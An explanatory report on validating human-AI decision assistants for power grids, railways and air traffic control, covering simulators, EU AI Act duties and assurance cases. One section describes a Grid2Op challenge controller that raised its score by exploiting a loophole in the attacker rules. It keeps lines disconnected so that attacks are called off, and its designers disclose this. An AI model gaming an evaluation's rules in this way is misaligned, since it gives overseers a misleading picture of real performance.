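# From simulation to live use: validating human-AI decision systems for critical infrastructure

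## Human-AI systems in control rooms and the simulators they are tested in

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger life or disrupt society, such as electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. Operators in control rooms watch these networks around the clock and step in when something has gone wrong or is about to, for example when a power line carries too much current, a train breaks down at a busy junction, or two aircraft are on course to pass too close. Software has helped with the watching for decades. AI assistants now also propose what to do, and some can carry it out. Because early versions are too risky to try on a live network, developers test these assistants in simulators, which contain a model of the network and, usually, some stand-in for everyone else who acts on it.

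AI4REALNET, a European research project, covers all three infrastructures. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 on just under €4 million, according to *AINETUS*, a presentation by its coordinator, Bessa, to the open-source foundation LF Energy. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) says the project aims to develop assistants that support human operators and learn from them, as well as autonomous systems that work under human supervision. The industrial partners, among them the French grid operator RTE and the Swiss and German railways, defined six use cases, two for each infrastructure, and the project has 62 indicators for judging the results. One of the grid use cases deals with moving from the simulator to live use, where the assistant has to cope with noisy and partly missing data and the operator can supply what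 the data lack.

### Hybrid intelligence

Decision-making by people and AI together is usually called hybrid intelligence. *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people instead of replacing them, and that achieves goals "unreachable by either humans or machines alone". An assistant that makes a dispatcher a little quicker may not meet that last condition, and neither may an excellent algorithm whose decisions a person simply approves. To check whether a given system meets it, a tester needs to measure the performance of the operators alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

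*From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams* (Dell'Anna, Murukannaiah and colleagues, 2026) presents a quality model for teams that combine humans and AI. The model is based on a questionnaire that consultants use to diagnose human teams, and on the views of 50 researchers about which of its properties carry over to teams with AI members. It has seven attributes (boundedness, interdependence, competency, purposefulness, initiative, normativity and effectiveness), which are refined into 16 narrower ones. One of these, under competency, is the degree to which members know each other's strengths and weaknesses. In a control room, that would include whether the operator can tell when a problem is beyond the assistant's abilities.

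They then had 57 people, working in 24 teams, write 48 short scenarios of human-AI teams succeeding or failing, and rate how much each attribute affected the outcome. In the failures, mutual dependency had the highest average rating, 3.96 out of 5, and some of the stories involved people relying on the AI without appropriate checks. The scenarios are imagined, and none is set in a grid, rail or air traffic control room (the nearest are eight about cybersecurity). The model is a decent checklist of what to look at, but it isn't evidence that a team with all 16 attributes would run a railway better. The first group of researchers also wondered whether an update to the algorithm amounts to a change of team member, since the interactions may change so much. If so, tests done before an update may not cover the team after it.

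In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe two arrangements for the railway, one highly automated and one based on joint decision-making. In the first, the AI detects a problem, chooses a response and executes it, while a supervisor reviews performance and adjusts settings such as delay thresholds. In the second, the dispatcher and the AI both look for solutions and check each other's. The difference lies in who reaches the individual decision, though the boundary is blurry in practice. Air traffic researchers, for example, also speak of "management by consent", where the AI acts once a person approves.

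The word "hybrid" causes some confusion in this literature because engineers also use it for programs that combine AI techniques, such as a neural network with hand-written safety rules. Such a program can run without any human involvement, and it does not count as a hybrid intelligent system here.

### Who decides what

In a grid control room, the typical problem is congestion. A line heats up as it carries more current, and if it stays above its thermal limit, protection equipment disconnects it. The power then shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn. Operators therefore check for overloads in the grid as it is now and as it would be after losing any one element. They can change how the lines connect, move generation from one power station to another, limit consumption or use batteries. The perspective paper by Mussi and colleagues describes a process that relies on experience,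 in which engineers explore options by hand and verify them in a simulation. The last time to decide on an option is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If a line will trip in fifteen minutes and a power station needs ten to respond, the operator has five minutes to decide. Other control centres, field crews, market participants and the operators of connected grids may also be involved, and rules determine in advance who leads.

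Train dispatchers deal with disruption to a dense timetable. *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) execute more than 10,000 train runs over more than 13,000 switches on a typical day. When a train fails, the dispatcher can change the speed, route, order or platform of other trains. The dispatcher has minutes to do this in an emergency and up to a few hours for milder adjustments. Each operation centre manages one region, so a sensible local fix can delay trains in another. These decisions also affect train operators, maintenance teams, connecting transport services and passengers.

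Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, mostly by instructing pilots to change course, height or speed. Others involved include controllers of adjacent airspace, airlines, airports, the air force and EUROCONTROL's network manager, which balances traffic across Europe. AI4REALNET's air traffic cases are instead about how a supervisor should divide the airspace into sectors so that no controller has too much to handle, and how to route traffic around military areas. Much of the simulator research below is about keeping aircraft apart.

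All three are multi-party decision environments, meaning real or simulated settings in which several people, organisations or AI agents act on the same system and affect one another. They are hard to model because each party has its own information and aims, and will react to what the others do.

### Grid2Op, Flatland and BlueSky

AI4REALNET uses one open-source simulator for each of its three infrastructures, and AI researchers run them all in the same kind of loop. The program under test, called an agent, receives a description of the current state and picks an action. The simulator then computes the next state and, in most set-ups, a reward. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This takes a very large number of rounds, which is one reason the simulators are simple and fast.

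**Grid2Op**, from RTE, is the platform for the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) gives the rules of the 2026 edition, the AI4REALNET challenge. At each five-minute step, the agent sees the grid's connections and power flows, the state of the generators, a forecast of demand and renewable output for the next hour, and the time left until each planned outage. It may connect or disconnect lines, split a substation so that its lines meet at two points instead of one, adjust generators, cut back wind and solar output, and charge or discharge storage. It may change at most one substation and one line per step in each of three regions, and it cannot switch the same element again for three steps.

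The simulator tracks each line's loading, $\rho = |I|/\bar{I}$, which is the current divided by the thermal limit. A line trips if $\rho$ stays above 1 for more than three consecutive steps, or immediately if $\rho$ exceeds 2. An "opponent" program also disconnects lines without warning, nominally once every 32 hours in each region and for two hours on average. A scenario ends early if the power-flow calculation finds no solution or the generators cannot meet the demands on them.

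The score for a scenario is

$$0.8\,C_{\text{op}} + 0.2\,C_{\text{lc}},$$

where both terms lie between −100 and 100. The operating term $C_{\text{op}}$ falls as losses, interventions and blackouts cost more. Its scale has three fixed points: −100 for immediate failure, 0 for doing nothing, and 80 for a policy that only reconnects lines on an imaginary network without overload protection. The low-carbon term $C_{\text{lc}}$ rises with the share of available renewable energy that reaches the grid. A score of 70 is therefore not 70 per cent of anything. It is a position on a scale that the organisers drew.

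**Flatland**, from SBB, Deutsche Bahn and a community of AI researchers, models a railway as a two-dimensional grid of cells, each with room for one train. A cell's track layout determines which neighbouring cells a train can enter, given the direction it faces. At every time step, each train gets one of five commands: go forward, turn left, turn right, stop, or carry on as before. Trains cannot reverse except at a dead end, and at a switch they have at most two ways to go. If a command is illegal, or if the next cell will have another train in it, the simulator substitutes "carry on as before". This makes collisions impossible, but an algorithm can still cause delays, for example by letting two trains meet head-on on a single track, where they block each other.

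In the 2020 version of Flatland, each train lost a point for every step before it reached its destination, and all trains shared a bonus once the last one arrived. *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM* (2022) describes the newer Flatland3, in which trains run at different speeds and break down at random. Each train has a latest arrival time and is penalised in proportion to how late it is, and the total is scaled to a score between 0 and 1. Mohanty and colleagues acknowledge that Flatland is simplified. SBB has a much more detailed physical simulator, but trying out new ideas in it is slow, and they intended Flatland for finding promising methods to take back to the detailed model.

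**BlueSky**, which TU Delft has led since 2013, has the most realistic physics of the three. It includes performance models of real aircraft types and a worldwide navigation database. Its developers did not design it for reinforcement learning, as *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2020) points out, and it has no standard score. Each research group therefore writes a text file with the aircraft, routes and departure times, then decides what to reward. *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller* (2019) let its agents change aircraft speeds every 12 seconds to maintain safe separation with little delay. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Quiet and Safe UAM Traffic Management* (2025), the agent changed the altitudes of small aircraft over Austin, and the reward combined vertical separation with noise. *Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution with Graph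 Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) chose BlueSky partly because it can run different conflict-resolution methods on identical scenarios. But because each group chooses its own scenarios and rewards, two results "in BlueSky" may have little in common. The 2019 and 2020 studies also tested their controllers narrowly, starting the aircraft from the same positions in every run.

The larger omissions concern the other parties.

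| Simulator | In the real system | In these tests |
|---|---|---|
| Grid2Op | Operators of other regions and connected grids | One agent commands all regions; nothing lies beyond the edge of the network |
| Grid2Op | Customers and market participants | Ready-made series of demand and generation |
| Grid2Op | Attackers | A program that removes lines under fixed rules |
| Flatland | Drivers, and dispatchers of adjoining areas | None; every legal command takes effect |
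| Flatland | Passengers and maintenance crews | At most, random breakdowns |
| BlueSky | Pilots | Aircraft models that obey each command |
| BlueSky | Airlines and adjacent controllers | Lines in a scenario file |

A simulator can be called "multi-agent" without modelling control centres with competing interests, such as two that would each prefer the other to take the delay. In the position paper, Mussi and colleagues list Grid2Op as a single-agent environment, Flatland as multi-agent and BlueSky as either, but Flatland's agents are trains that share one goal.

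These set-ups also lack an operator who has to notice the proposal, understand it and agree to it while two alarms are sounding. The competition scores come from runs without people, but laboratories can add people to the simulation. BlueSky connects to separate controller displays and to stations where humans play the pilots, and AI4REALNET's AINETUS platform joins Grid2Op to an interface on which an operator watches the grid and chooses among the AI's suggestions.

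### What a score of 72.93 consists of

In 2026, Krame Kadurha and colleagues submitted an entry whose controller has no learned component. It generates candidate actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and applies the one that scores best on congestion, wasted renewable energy and cost. The test network has 118 buses (connection points) and 186 lines, while the French grid has more than 10,000 lines. Each scenario lasts a week, or 2,016 steps of five minutes.

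On the 208 scenarios behind the leaderboard, the controller scored 72.93 and completed the whole week in 184. It used 17,384 seconds of computing, about 84 seconds per simulated week, while the other four entries in the top five used between 6,744 and 57,763 seconds in total. Five minutes were available for each decision, but 99 per cent took less than 0.77 seconds and the slowest took 10.2, so speed is not the obstacle. On a second set of 208 scenarios, which the organisers had held back, the controller completed more weeks (189) but scored only 64.39. Its designers have not found out why. They had used the leaderboard scenarios to compare 14 variants of the controller, which probably raised the 72.93 somewhat, but that would not explain why it completed more weeks on the second set.

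Some of the performance comes from a loophole. Under the challenge's rules, the opponent abandons an attack on a region if any line it could target there is already out of service, so the controller deliberately keeps one such line disconnected in each region. In 764 scenarios on the team's own computers, 62 attacks took place and the controller completed 706 weeks. Without the step that disconnects the lines, 2,378 attacks took place and it completed 679 weeks. The rule also penalizes reconnecting lines. A controller that did only that finished 92 weeks, against 152 for one that did nothing, because each reconnection exposed the region to attack again. Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose this and add that an attacker free to choose another line could exploit the redundancy lost by keeping lines disconnected.

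The controller's software also behaved differently on the team's computers and on the challenge platform. The controller uses sensitivity factors, which estimate how the flow on one line changes when another line opens or a generator changes its output. These factors depend on how the grid is currently connected. On the team's computers, the code recalculated them at every step. On the challenge platform, the same code read the connections from a copy of the environment that never advanced, so the factors stayed as they were at the start of the week. The controller on the leaderboard was therefore slightly different from the one the team had studied. It is unclear how much this hurt performance, because the scenarios also differed. Since two simulator installations with the same rules can diverge unintentionally, the interface between an assistant and a real control room deserves at least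 as much scrutiny.

### Verification, validation and digital twins

The mismatch and the loophole are different kinds of problem. Verification means checking that a system or simulator matches its specification. The stale sensitivity factors are a verification problem because the design specified current values and the running program had old ones. Someone could find the error by carefully comparing the program with the design, without knowing anything about real grids.

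Validation means checking that a system or simulator is adequate for its intended use in the world. Here the loophole is the better example. The opponent follows its written rules, the controller does what its designers wanted, and every line of code could pass inspection. The trouble is that real attackers do not call off an attack because one line happens to be open. No amount of checking against the specification will find that, since the specification is what is wrong. (L2RPN also has a "validation phase", but in the machine-learning sense of scenarios set aside for comparing versions of a program. They come from the same simulator, and a good result on them leaves the question about the world where it was.)

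Whether a simulator is valid depends on what it is used for. Flatland may be adequate for comparing how well two algorithms handle a hundred trains but useless for predicting tomorrow's delays in Zurich.

One common response is to build a more faithful simulator, in particular a digital twin, which simulates a specific real system and is updated with data from it. The tests above do not use one. The 118-bus network is a benchmark, Flatland's training maps come from a random generator, and researchers wrote the traffic for the BlueSky studies. BluebirdDT, which researchers have used to test AI on air traffic control, is closer to a digital twin. A twin helps most with what sensors can measure, such as line flows or aircraft positions. Sensors cannot measure the intentions of the dispatcher in the next region, so a twin does not automatically model that dispatcher well.

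### An invented example: the switching assistant

The following case and its numbers are invented, although TenneT's GridOptions is a real tool of a related kind. A regional control room in a transmission company has an AI assistant that monitors power lines for overloads and proposes switching actions to relieve them, such as opening a line or splitting a substation. The operator on shift accepts, changes or refuses each proposal. Most proposals are routine, but ten a day, or 3,650 a year, are consequential, meaning that a bad one could trip further lines or cut off customers if the operator carried it out.

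The assistant has done very well in a simulator much like Grid2Op. Suppose a line is at 104 per cent of its limit and the assistant proposes splitting a substation, which would bring the line down to 91 per cent but also push power into the neighbouring company's grid. The simulator treats that grid as a fixed load at the edge of the network. In live use, the grid has its own control room, where an operator may have seen the same overload and be about to switch something too.

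## What has to be shown before deployment, and to whom

Before the switching assistant proposes anything in the real control room, the transmission company has to satisfy the authority that supervises it, its own management, and the operators who will use the tool. Neighbouring companies also have a stake, because some of the effects will reach their lines. Operators mostly want to know whether the tool makes a hard shift easier, while the authority wants to know how it can fail and who will notice, so the company could convince every operator and still have little of the evidence the authority needs.

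### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is a property of a system, whereas trust is users' willingness to rely on it. To assess trustworthiness before deployment, someone has to break it down into claims that could turn out to be false. Six properties cover most of what regulators and engineers ask about. The examples below use invented numbers for the switching assistant.

| Property | Meaning | A claim that someone could check |
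|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The system does its job consistently in its intended conditions | At most one in 10,000 consequential proposals is dangerous |
| Robustness | It still does so when inputs are noisy, missing or wrong | The same rate holds when 5 per cent of line measurements are missing |
| Recovery | Performance returns after a disturbance | Fifteen minutes after a lost data link returns, proposals are as good as before |
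| Security | Attackers cannot steer it | Hired testers with access to the data feed fail to provoke a dangerous proposal |
| Effective human oversight | People can spot a bad proposal and refuse it in time | Operators refuse nine out of ten planted bad proposals within five minutes |
| Accountability | People can establish what happened and who answers for it | For every accepted proposal, the log holds the input data and the name of the approver |

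Operators could sincerely praise an assistant in a survey even if it made dangerous proposals five times as often as the reliability claim in the table allows. Suppose one in 2,000 of its consequential proposals is dangerous. With 3,650 consequential proposals a year, the control room receives nearly two dangerous ones annually. If 20 operators share the shifts equally, each sees about 180 consequential proposals a year and meets a dangerous one roughly once in eleven years. In a typical year, 18 of the 20 will see none.

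Their trust may also weaken oversight. People who have approved hundreds of good proposals tend to check the next one less carefully (automation bias), so a popular tool can get less scrutiny than an unpopular one. Too little trust is also a problem, because operators who ignore a sound assistant get no benefit from it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes how TenneT's GridOptions tries to avoid both problems by giving operators evidence for and against a range of options, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject.

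Trust surveys are worth doing because they help predict how people will use a tool, but they can't replace the reliability figure.

### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July according to the law firm Cooley. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amended text with the changes marked. The high-risk list includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

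It is debatable whether the switching assistant is a safety component. A component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The Omnibus excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of, for example, user assistance, performance optimisation or service efficiency. The company could argue that its assistant only helps operators find cheaper solutions, and that the protection equipment on the lines provides the safety function. However, under the Omnibus, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety also qualifies as a safety component, and a bad switching action could cut power to people who depend on electrical medical equipment at home.

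The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the classification. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes their infrastructure category as narrow, with several conditions that must all be met. However, the law firm Cuatrecasas reports that under the same guidelines, human involvement does not rule out high-risk status, so the company can't avoid that status just because an operator approves each action. The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do not materially influence decisions, but the provider has to document that assessment. Claiming no material influence would be odd for an assistant installed to help operators decide. The company would be wise to plan for high-risk status.

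EU rail law is one of several product laws with their own approval procedures, and most of the Act does not apply directly to high-risk systems covered by these laws. A tool for air traffic controllers seems to fall outside both of the Act's high-risk lists, because the entry for the main civil aviation regulation is limited to unmanned aircraft. In both sectors, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components.

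The Omnibus also delayed the duties on high-risk systems, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including electricity, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Data Protection Report (2026), the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to finish the technical standards. Once the EU publishes the references to those standards, authorities will assume that a provider that follows them meets the corresponding duties (a "presumption of conformity").

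A system in service before the relevant date generally stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. This creates a slightly perverse incentive, because a company that rushed its assistant into the control room in November 2027 could avoid the duties for some time.

### What the provider has to show

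The duties fall mainly on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A transmission company that builds its own assistant is therefore both provider and user.

The provider has to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use, covering both intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as an operator approving everything during a difficult night. Before the system goes into service, the provider has to test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. The Act requires the thresholds to suit the system's intended purpose but does not set a numerical failure target.

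The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy against which the provider tested and validated the system, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, especially those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. For the switching assistant, these other systems would plausibly include those used in the neighbouring control room. The Act lists poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes among the security attacks to guard against.

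The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely. The system must log events automatically, and the provider must set out in writing who is responsible for what. A "reject" button partly meets these requirements, but it doesn't help an operator who has no time to decide whether to use it.

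The Act's articles on testing do not mention simulators, so simulation is admissible but has no special standing. The main constraint comes from the rules on data. Even for an AI system that involves no training, test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and must reflect, as far as the intended purpose requires, the geographical, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will work. A simulator that treats the neighbouring grid as a fixed load seems open to challenge on the last requirement, though this is only one reading of general wording, and the coming standards may be more lenient.

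### Permission to test on the live system

The Act does not cover research, development or testing before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It therefore does not restrict simulator work at this stage. The rules for real-world tests have applied since August 2026, more than a year before the high-risk duties take effect, and provide two main routes.

In a regulatory sandbox, a provider develops and tests a system for a limited time under a plan agreed with an authority. Each member state must have a sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the previous deadline. At the end of the testing, the authority reports on the activities and results, and other authorities must take this report "positively into account" when they assess the system. A provider that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act,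 but it remains liable for any damage to third parties.

The other route is a test outside a sandbox. For the switching assistant, the company would submit a plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test may last six months and can be extended once by another six. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's outputs. The company must report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If it can't immediately reduce the risk, it must suspend the test.

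Some of these conditions are hard to apply in a control room. Test subjects have to give informed consent and may withdraw at any time without giving a reason. If operators count as subjects, the shift plan has to allow for withdrawals. Reversibility is also complicated, because an operator can reclose a line but can't undo a blackout that happened while it was open.

A six-month test can also miss rare failures. If one in 2,000 of the switching assistant's proposals were dangerous, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of completing the test without making a dangerous proposal.

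For railways, the Omnibus added a separate article that lets member states set up their own frameworks for live tests. These frameworks keep most of the conditions, including consent and the time limit, but not the requirement that outputs can be reversed and disregarded. The provider has to agree the test plan with the authority and cannot treat the authority's silence as approval. Whether a Swiss or German dispatching assistant could be tested under such a framework depends on national decisions, and Switzerland is not in the EU.

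### Aviation, functional safety and the guidance of December 2025

Aviation regulators have so far issued mostly draft guidance on AI. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, report drafts from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the US Federal Aviation Administration and the UK Civil Aviation Authority. EASA's concept paper distinguishes AI that assists people (level 1), AI that works in a team with them (level 2) and advanced automation with partial or no supervision (level 3). It pairs each draft objective with anticipated ways of meeting it. For example, the data should be complete and representative of a defined operational domain, and one suggested check is to divide that domain into cells and see whether the samples fill them. Keane and colleagues expect the eventual requirements to vary by application.

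Aviation already accepts simulator results as evidence about people. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the first course that trainee controllers take at NATS, the main UK air traffic service. It lasts five months and includes about 30 exercises in a high-fidelity simulator, with someone playing the pilots. UK regulation determines what the course has to cover, and instructors have since graded AI agents on an adapted version. However, the exercises take place in a fictional sector, and trainees who pass still need further training to get a licence. An AI agent that passes should probably get no more credit than a trainee, and arguably less, because examiners know much more about how people who do well in a simulator tend to behave elsewhere than about how AI agents do.

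Functional safety engineering deals with whether safety-related equipment responds correctly when something goes wrong, often measured against a limit on dangerous failures. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) discusses two recent documents that extend it to AI. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers AI in safety-related functions, including the option of surrounding the AI with non-AI safety functions. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers controllability: whether people can observe the system, how control passes to them, how the system reacts to uncertainty, and how to verify all this. Neither document is a full international standard or a law. The company can rehearse a handover to the operator many times in a simulator, but it still has to check the real installation, including whether the backup equipment works.

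Sharma and Pursiainen add a scheme for deciding how much human involvement a task needs. They would automate millisecond load balancing, because people are too slow for it, and require human approval for restoring service or reconfiguring a network. The switching assistant would therefore need human approval. They based the scheme on existing literature, not on any trial of their own. They also acknowledge that AI decision support can itself overload operators with alerts.

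CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* addresses infrastructure owners and operators more directly. Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical processes. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the non-binding guidance on 3 December 2025 with other US agencies and counterparts in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. CISA and its partners want operators to manage risks such as process models that drift over time and AI that bypasses safety processes.

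Drift limits what any test before deployment can establish, however good the simulator is. If the switching assistant learned from last year's grid and the company then adds a wind farm and two lines, the old test results describe the grid as it was before those changes. The company would need to know in advance which changes require a new test.

### AI4REALNET's 62 indicators

AI4REALNET has its own protocol for evaluating its assistants. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the protocol assesses technical performance and scalability, robustness and safety, and the balance between AI and human. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, CORDIS's summary of the project's work up to September 2025, reports 62 indicators and 12 scenarios across the three infrastructures. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* provides for two validation campaigns in realistic digital environments.

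Part of the protocol uses "perturbation agents", programs that simulate cyberattacks and failures. The researchers measure how well the assistant recovers from these, which the project treats as an addition to the AI Act's idea of robustness. Suppose false readings make a grid's switching assistant propose the wrong action and a line goes to 106 per cent of its limit. The assistant was not robust, but it is much better if it detects the problem and finds a remedy within two minutes than if it keeps proposing the same action for twenty.

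A simulator without people can measure only some of this.

| What the indicators cover | Simulator alone | Simulator with operators | Left for live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical performance, efficiency, scalability | Yes | Adds little | Whether real data give the same results |
| Robustness to failures and attacks | Yes, for disturbances that someone programmed | Shows whether operators notice | Disturbances nobody thought of |
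| Recovery | The software's part | The operator's part as well | Recovery that depends on field crews or neighbours |
| Workload, usability, trust | No | Yes, for the length of a session | Night shifts, boredom, real consequences |
| Learning between operator and AI, long-term effects | No | Only the beginnings | Most of it |

The protocol includes sessions in which operators use the project's InteractiveAI platform, so it covers much more than a competition score, but all of its testing is still done in simulation. Measurements also cannot determine what is acceptable. If 60 indicators look good and two look bad, someone has to decide whether the two matter.

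In the framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, which comes from the same project, a regulatory officer does the last check by comparing decisions with agreed trustworthiness indicators. That seems hard to apply to individual decisions in a control room, because an operator with five minutes left to relieve a line can't wait for an officer. Most of the checking would have to happen beforehand, on the system as a whole.

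### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. It starts with a claim, divides it into narrower claims, and attaches evidence to each. Digital Twin Hub's *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins* explains that a case needs both parts because claims are unfounded without evidence, and evidence such as a folder of test results is unexplained until it is tied to a claim. Engineers in safety-critical industries have written assurance cases for decades, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority recommends them.

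The top claim in the case by Keane and colleagues is that BluebirdDT, the digital twin of UK airspace, is accurate and faithful enough for its intended uses. They do not claim that any AI agent is safe or that the twin is ready for operational use. The claim covers high-altitude civil traffic handled by the London Area Control Centre, the trainee course, and "what-if" predictions for training and testing agents. Military and police flights are out of scope except where they affect civil traffic.

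The argument has four stages, each with its own comparison:

1. The data pipeline against the real world. The data include more than 20 million flights since 2016.
2. The virtual airspace, including its replays of past traffic, against the data.
3. Predicted aircraft trajectories against the replays.
4. The AI agents that use the twin.

Each stage depends on the one before, which helps to locate errors. For instance, the twin stores radar positions at six-second intervals. Comparing predictions with replays can't reveal what is lost between those positions, because both use the same intervals. Finding that error requires a comparison with the original data.

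The researchers also found that some records labelled "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. They used radar data to measure how long pilots waited, then corrected the labels. The twin does not yet support holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. Knowing about these problems helps in judging whether an agent's good result is meaningful.

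The replays in the third stage, however, contain the instructions that human controllers gave. An AI agent will give different ones, and there is no record of what the aircraft would have done in response. Accurate predictions under the original instructions are decent evidence that predictions will also be accurate under slightly different ones, because the aircraft obey the same physics. That evidence weakens as the agent's way of controlling traffic moves further from a person's.

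Keane and colleagues set out the evidence they would need to assure the twin for its limited purpose, but they do not yet claim to have assured it. They deliberately leave out security, safety and explainability, which would require further arguments. The online platform they use has a separate case study, TEA Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, whose goal is the explainability of one agent trained in the same twin.

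### An assurance case for the switching assistant

A first sketch for the invented control room might look like this.

**Top claim.** The assistant is acceptable for advisory use in this control room, on the present network, for one year.

- **Simulated performance.** At most one in 10,000 consequential proposals is dangerous in the simulator. *Evidence:* test runs against a threshold set beforehand.
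- **Grid physics.** For the same switching actions, the simulator and the real grid show nearly the same line loadings. *Evidence:* recordings of past switching.
- **Transfer premise.** Proposals that are safe in the simulator are also safe in live use, where neighbours, customers and field crews react in their own ways. *Evidence:* none so far.
- **Human oversight.** Operators refuse most bad proposals in time. *Evidence:* simulator sessions with operators.
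- **Change.** The company reopens the case after any significant update to the assistant or the grid. *Evidence:* a written procedure and the logs.

The transfer premise is that evidence from simulation also applies to live use. Suppose the operator accepts the substation split that should bring the overloaded line down to 91 per cent. At the same moment, the neighbouring control room opens one of its own lines to deal with the same overload, and the first line ends up at 108 per cent. The claim about grid physics is still true, because the simulator would have calculated 108 per cent correctly if its input had included the second action. The claim about simulated performance is also still true. But the top claim is now in doubt, and more runs in the same simulator would not have revealed the problem.

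The human oversight claim doesn't make up for this, because the operator saw a sensible proposal and a correct calculation, and had no reason to refuse unless the neighbour phoned.

### The objection from confirmation bias

Critics object that assurance cases invite confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will find reasons to think so. She thinks they should look for ways it could be unsafe.

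The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The type had a recent safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for thirty years was safe anyway. They treated their trust in the aircraft, in the sense defined above, as evidence that it was trustworthy.

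People who don't write an assurance case still rely on an argument, but they leave it unwritten. If the company deployed the switching assistant because of its simulator score, it would be assuming the transfer premise without saying so. Writing the premise down, with "none so far" next to it, gives a critic something to attack, but this helps only if the critic reads the case and has some power to stop the project. Having an independent adviser did not help in the Nimrod case.

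Other replies change how people write the cases. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists who work on assurance, want authors to record "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and to say how they dealt with each. Authors can also publish the case before they have the results, which makes it harder to lower a threshold afterwards. Keane and colleagues have gone some way towards this by publishing an unfinished case. Neither practice guarantees that someone will think of the right defeater, but authors would at least be embarrassed to list none.

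Assurance cases also go out of date if nobody updates them, in the same way as the models in CISA's warning about drift. The UK innovation agency Digital Catapult describes the assurance of digital twins as "largely static", and the Alan Turing Institute is leading an 11-month project, DARTER, to make it continuous.

Leveson's objection seems right about how people often write these cases, but it is less convincing as a reason to do without them, because a simulator score with no argument is at least as easy to believe for bad reasons. For the switching assistant, the company could ask someone outside the project to try to disprove the transfer premise. That person might begin by collecting a year of logs from both control rooms and counting how often both acted on the same overload within the same five minutes.

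## When a pass in simulation is evidence about the real system

The switching assistant's assurance case relies on the unsupported premise that proposals which are safe in the simulator are also safe in live use. To get evidence for this, the company has to judge whether its simulator is suitable for testing the premise, then measure how often proposals that pass in the simulator go wrong on the real network. Engineers have judged simulators for decades, but they have much less experience checking how individual proposals that pass in simulation perform in the real world. The most direct attempt so far, from August 2026, used household lights to make this comparison.

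### Validity for a stated purpose

According to *Verification and validation of simulation models* (Sargent, 2013), a simulator's validity depends on what it is used for, so a model that has to answer several questions needs a separate validation for each. A model is invalid if it is too inaccurate under even one set of conditions, and success under many conditions does not guarantee success under the others. Sargent also advises developers to decide how much accuracy they need before they build the model, or very early on, because otherwise they may be tempted to settle for whatever accuracy they got.

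Calling a simulator "validated" means little without saying what it is valid for. The switching assistant's simulator, for example, may be valid for predicting line loadings right after a switching action but not for predicting whether a line will still be within its limit ten minutes later, after the neighbours have reacted.

More detail does not always make a simulation better. Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, recommends the simplest model that serves the purpose. For testing the switching assistant, a crude model of the neighbouring control room would probably be more useful than a finer model of how lines heat up.

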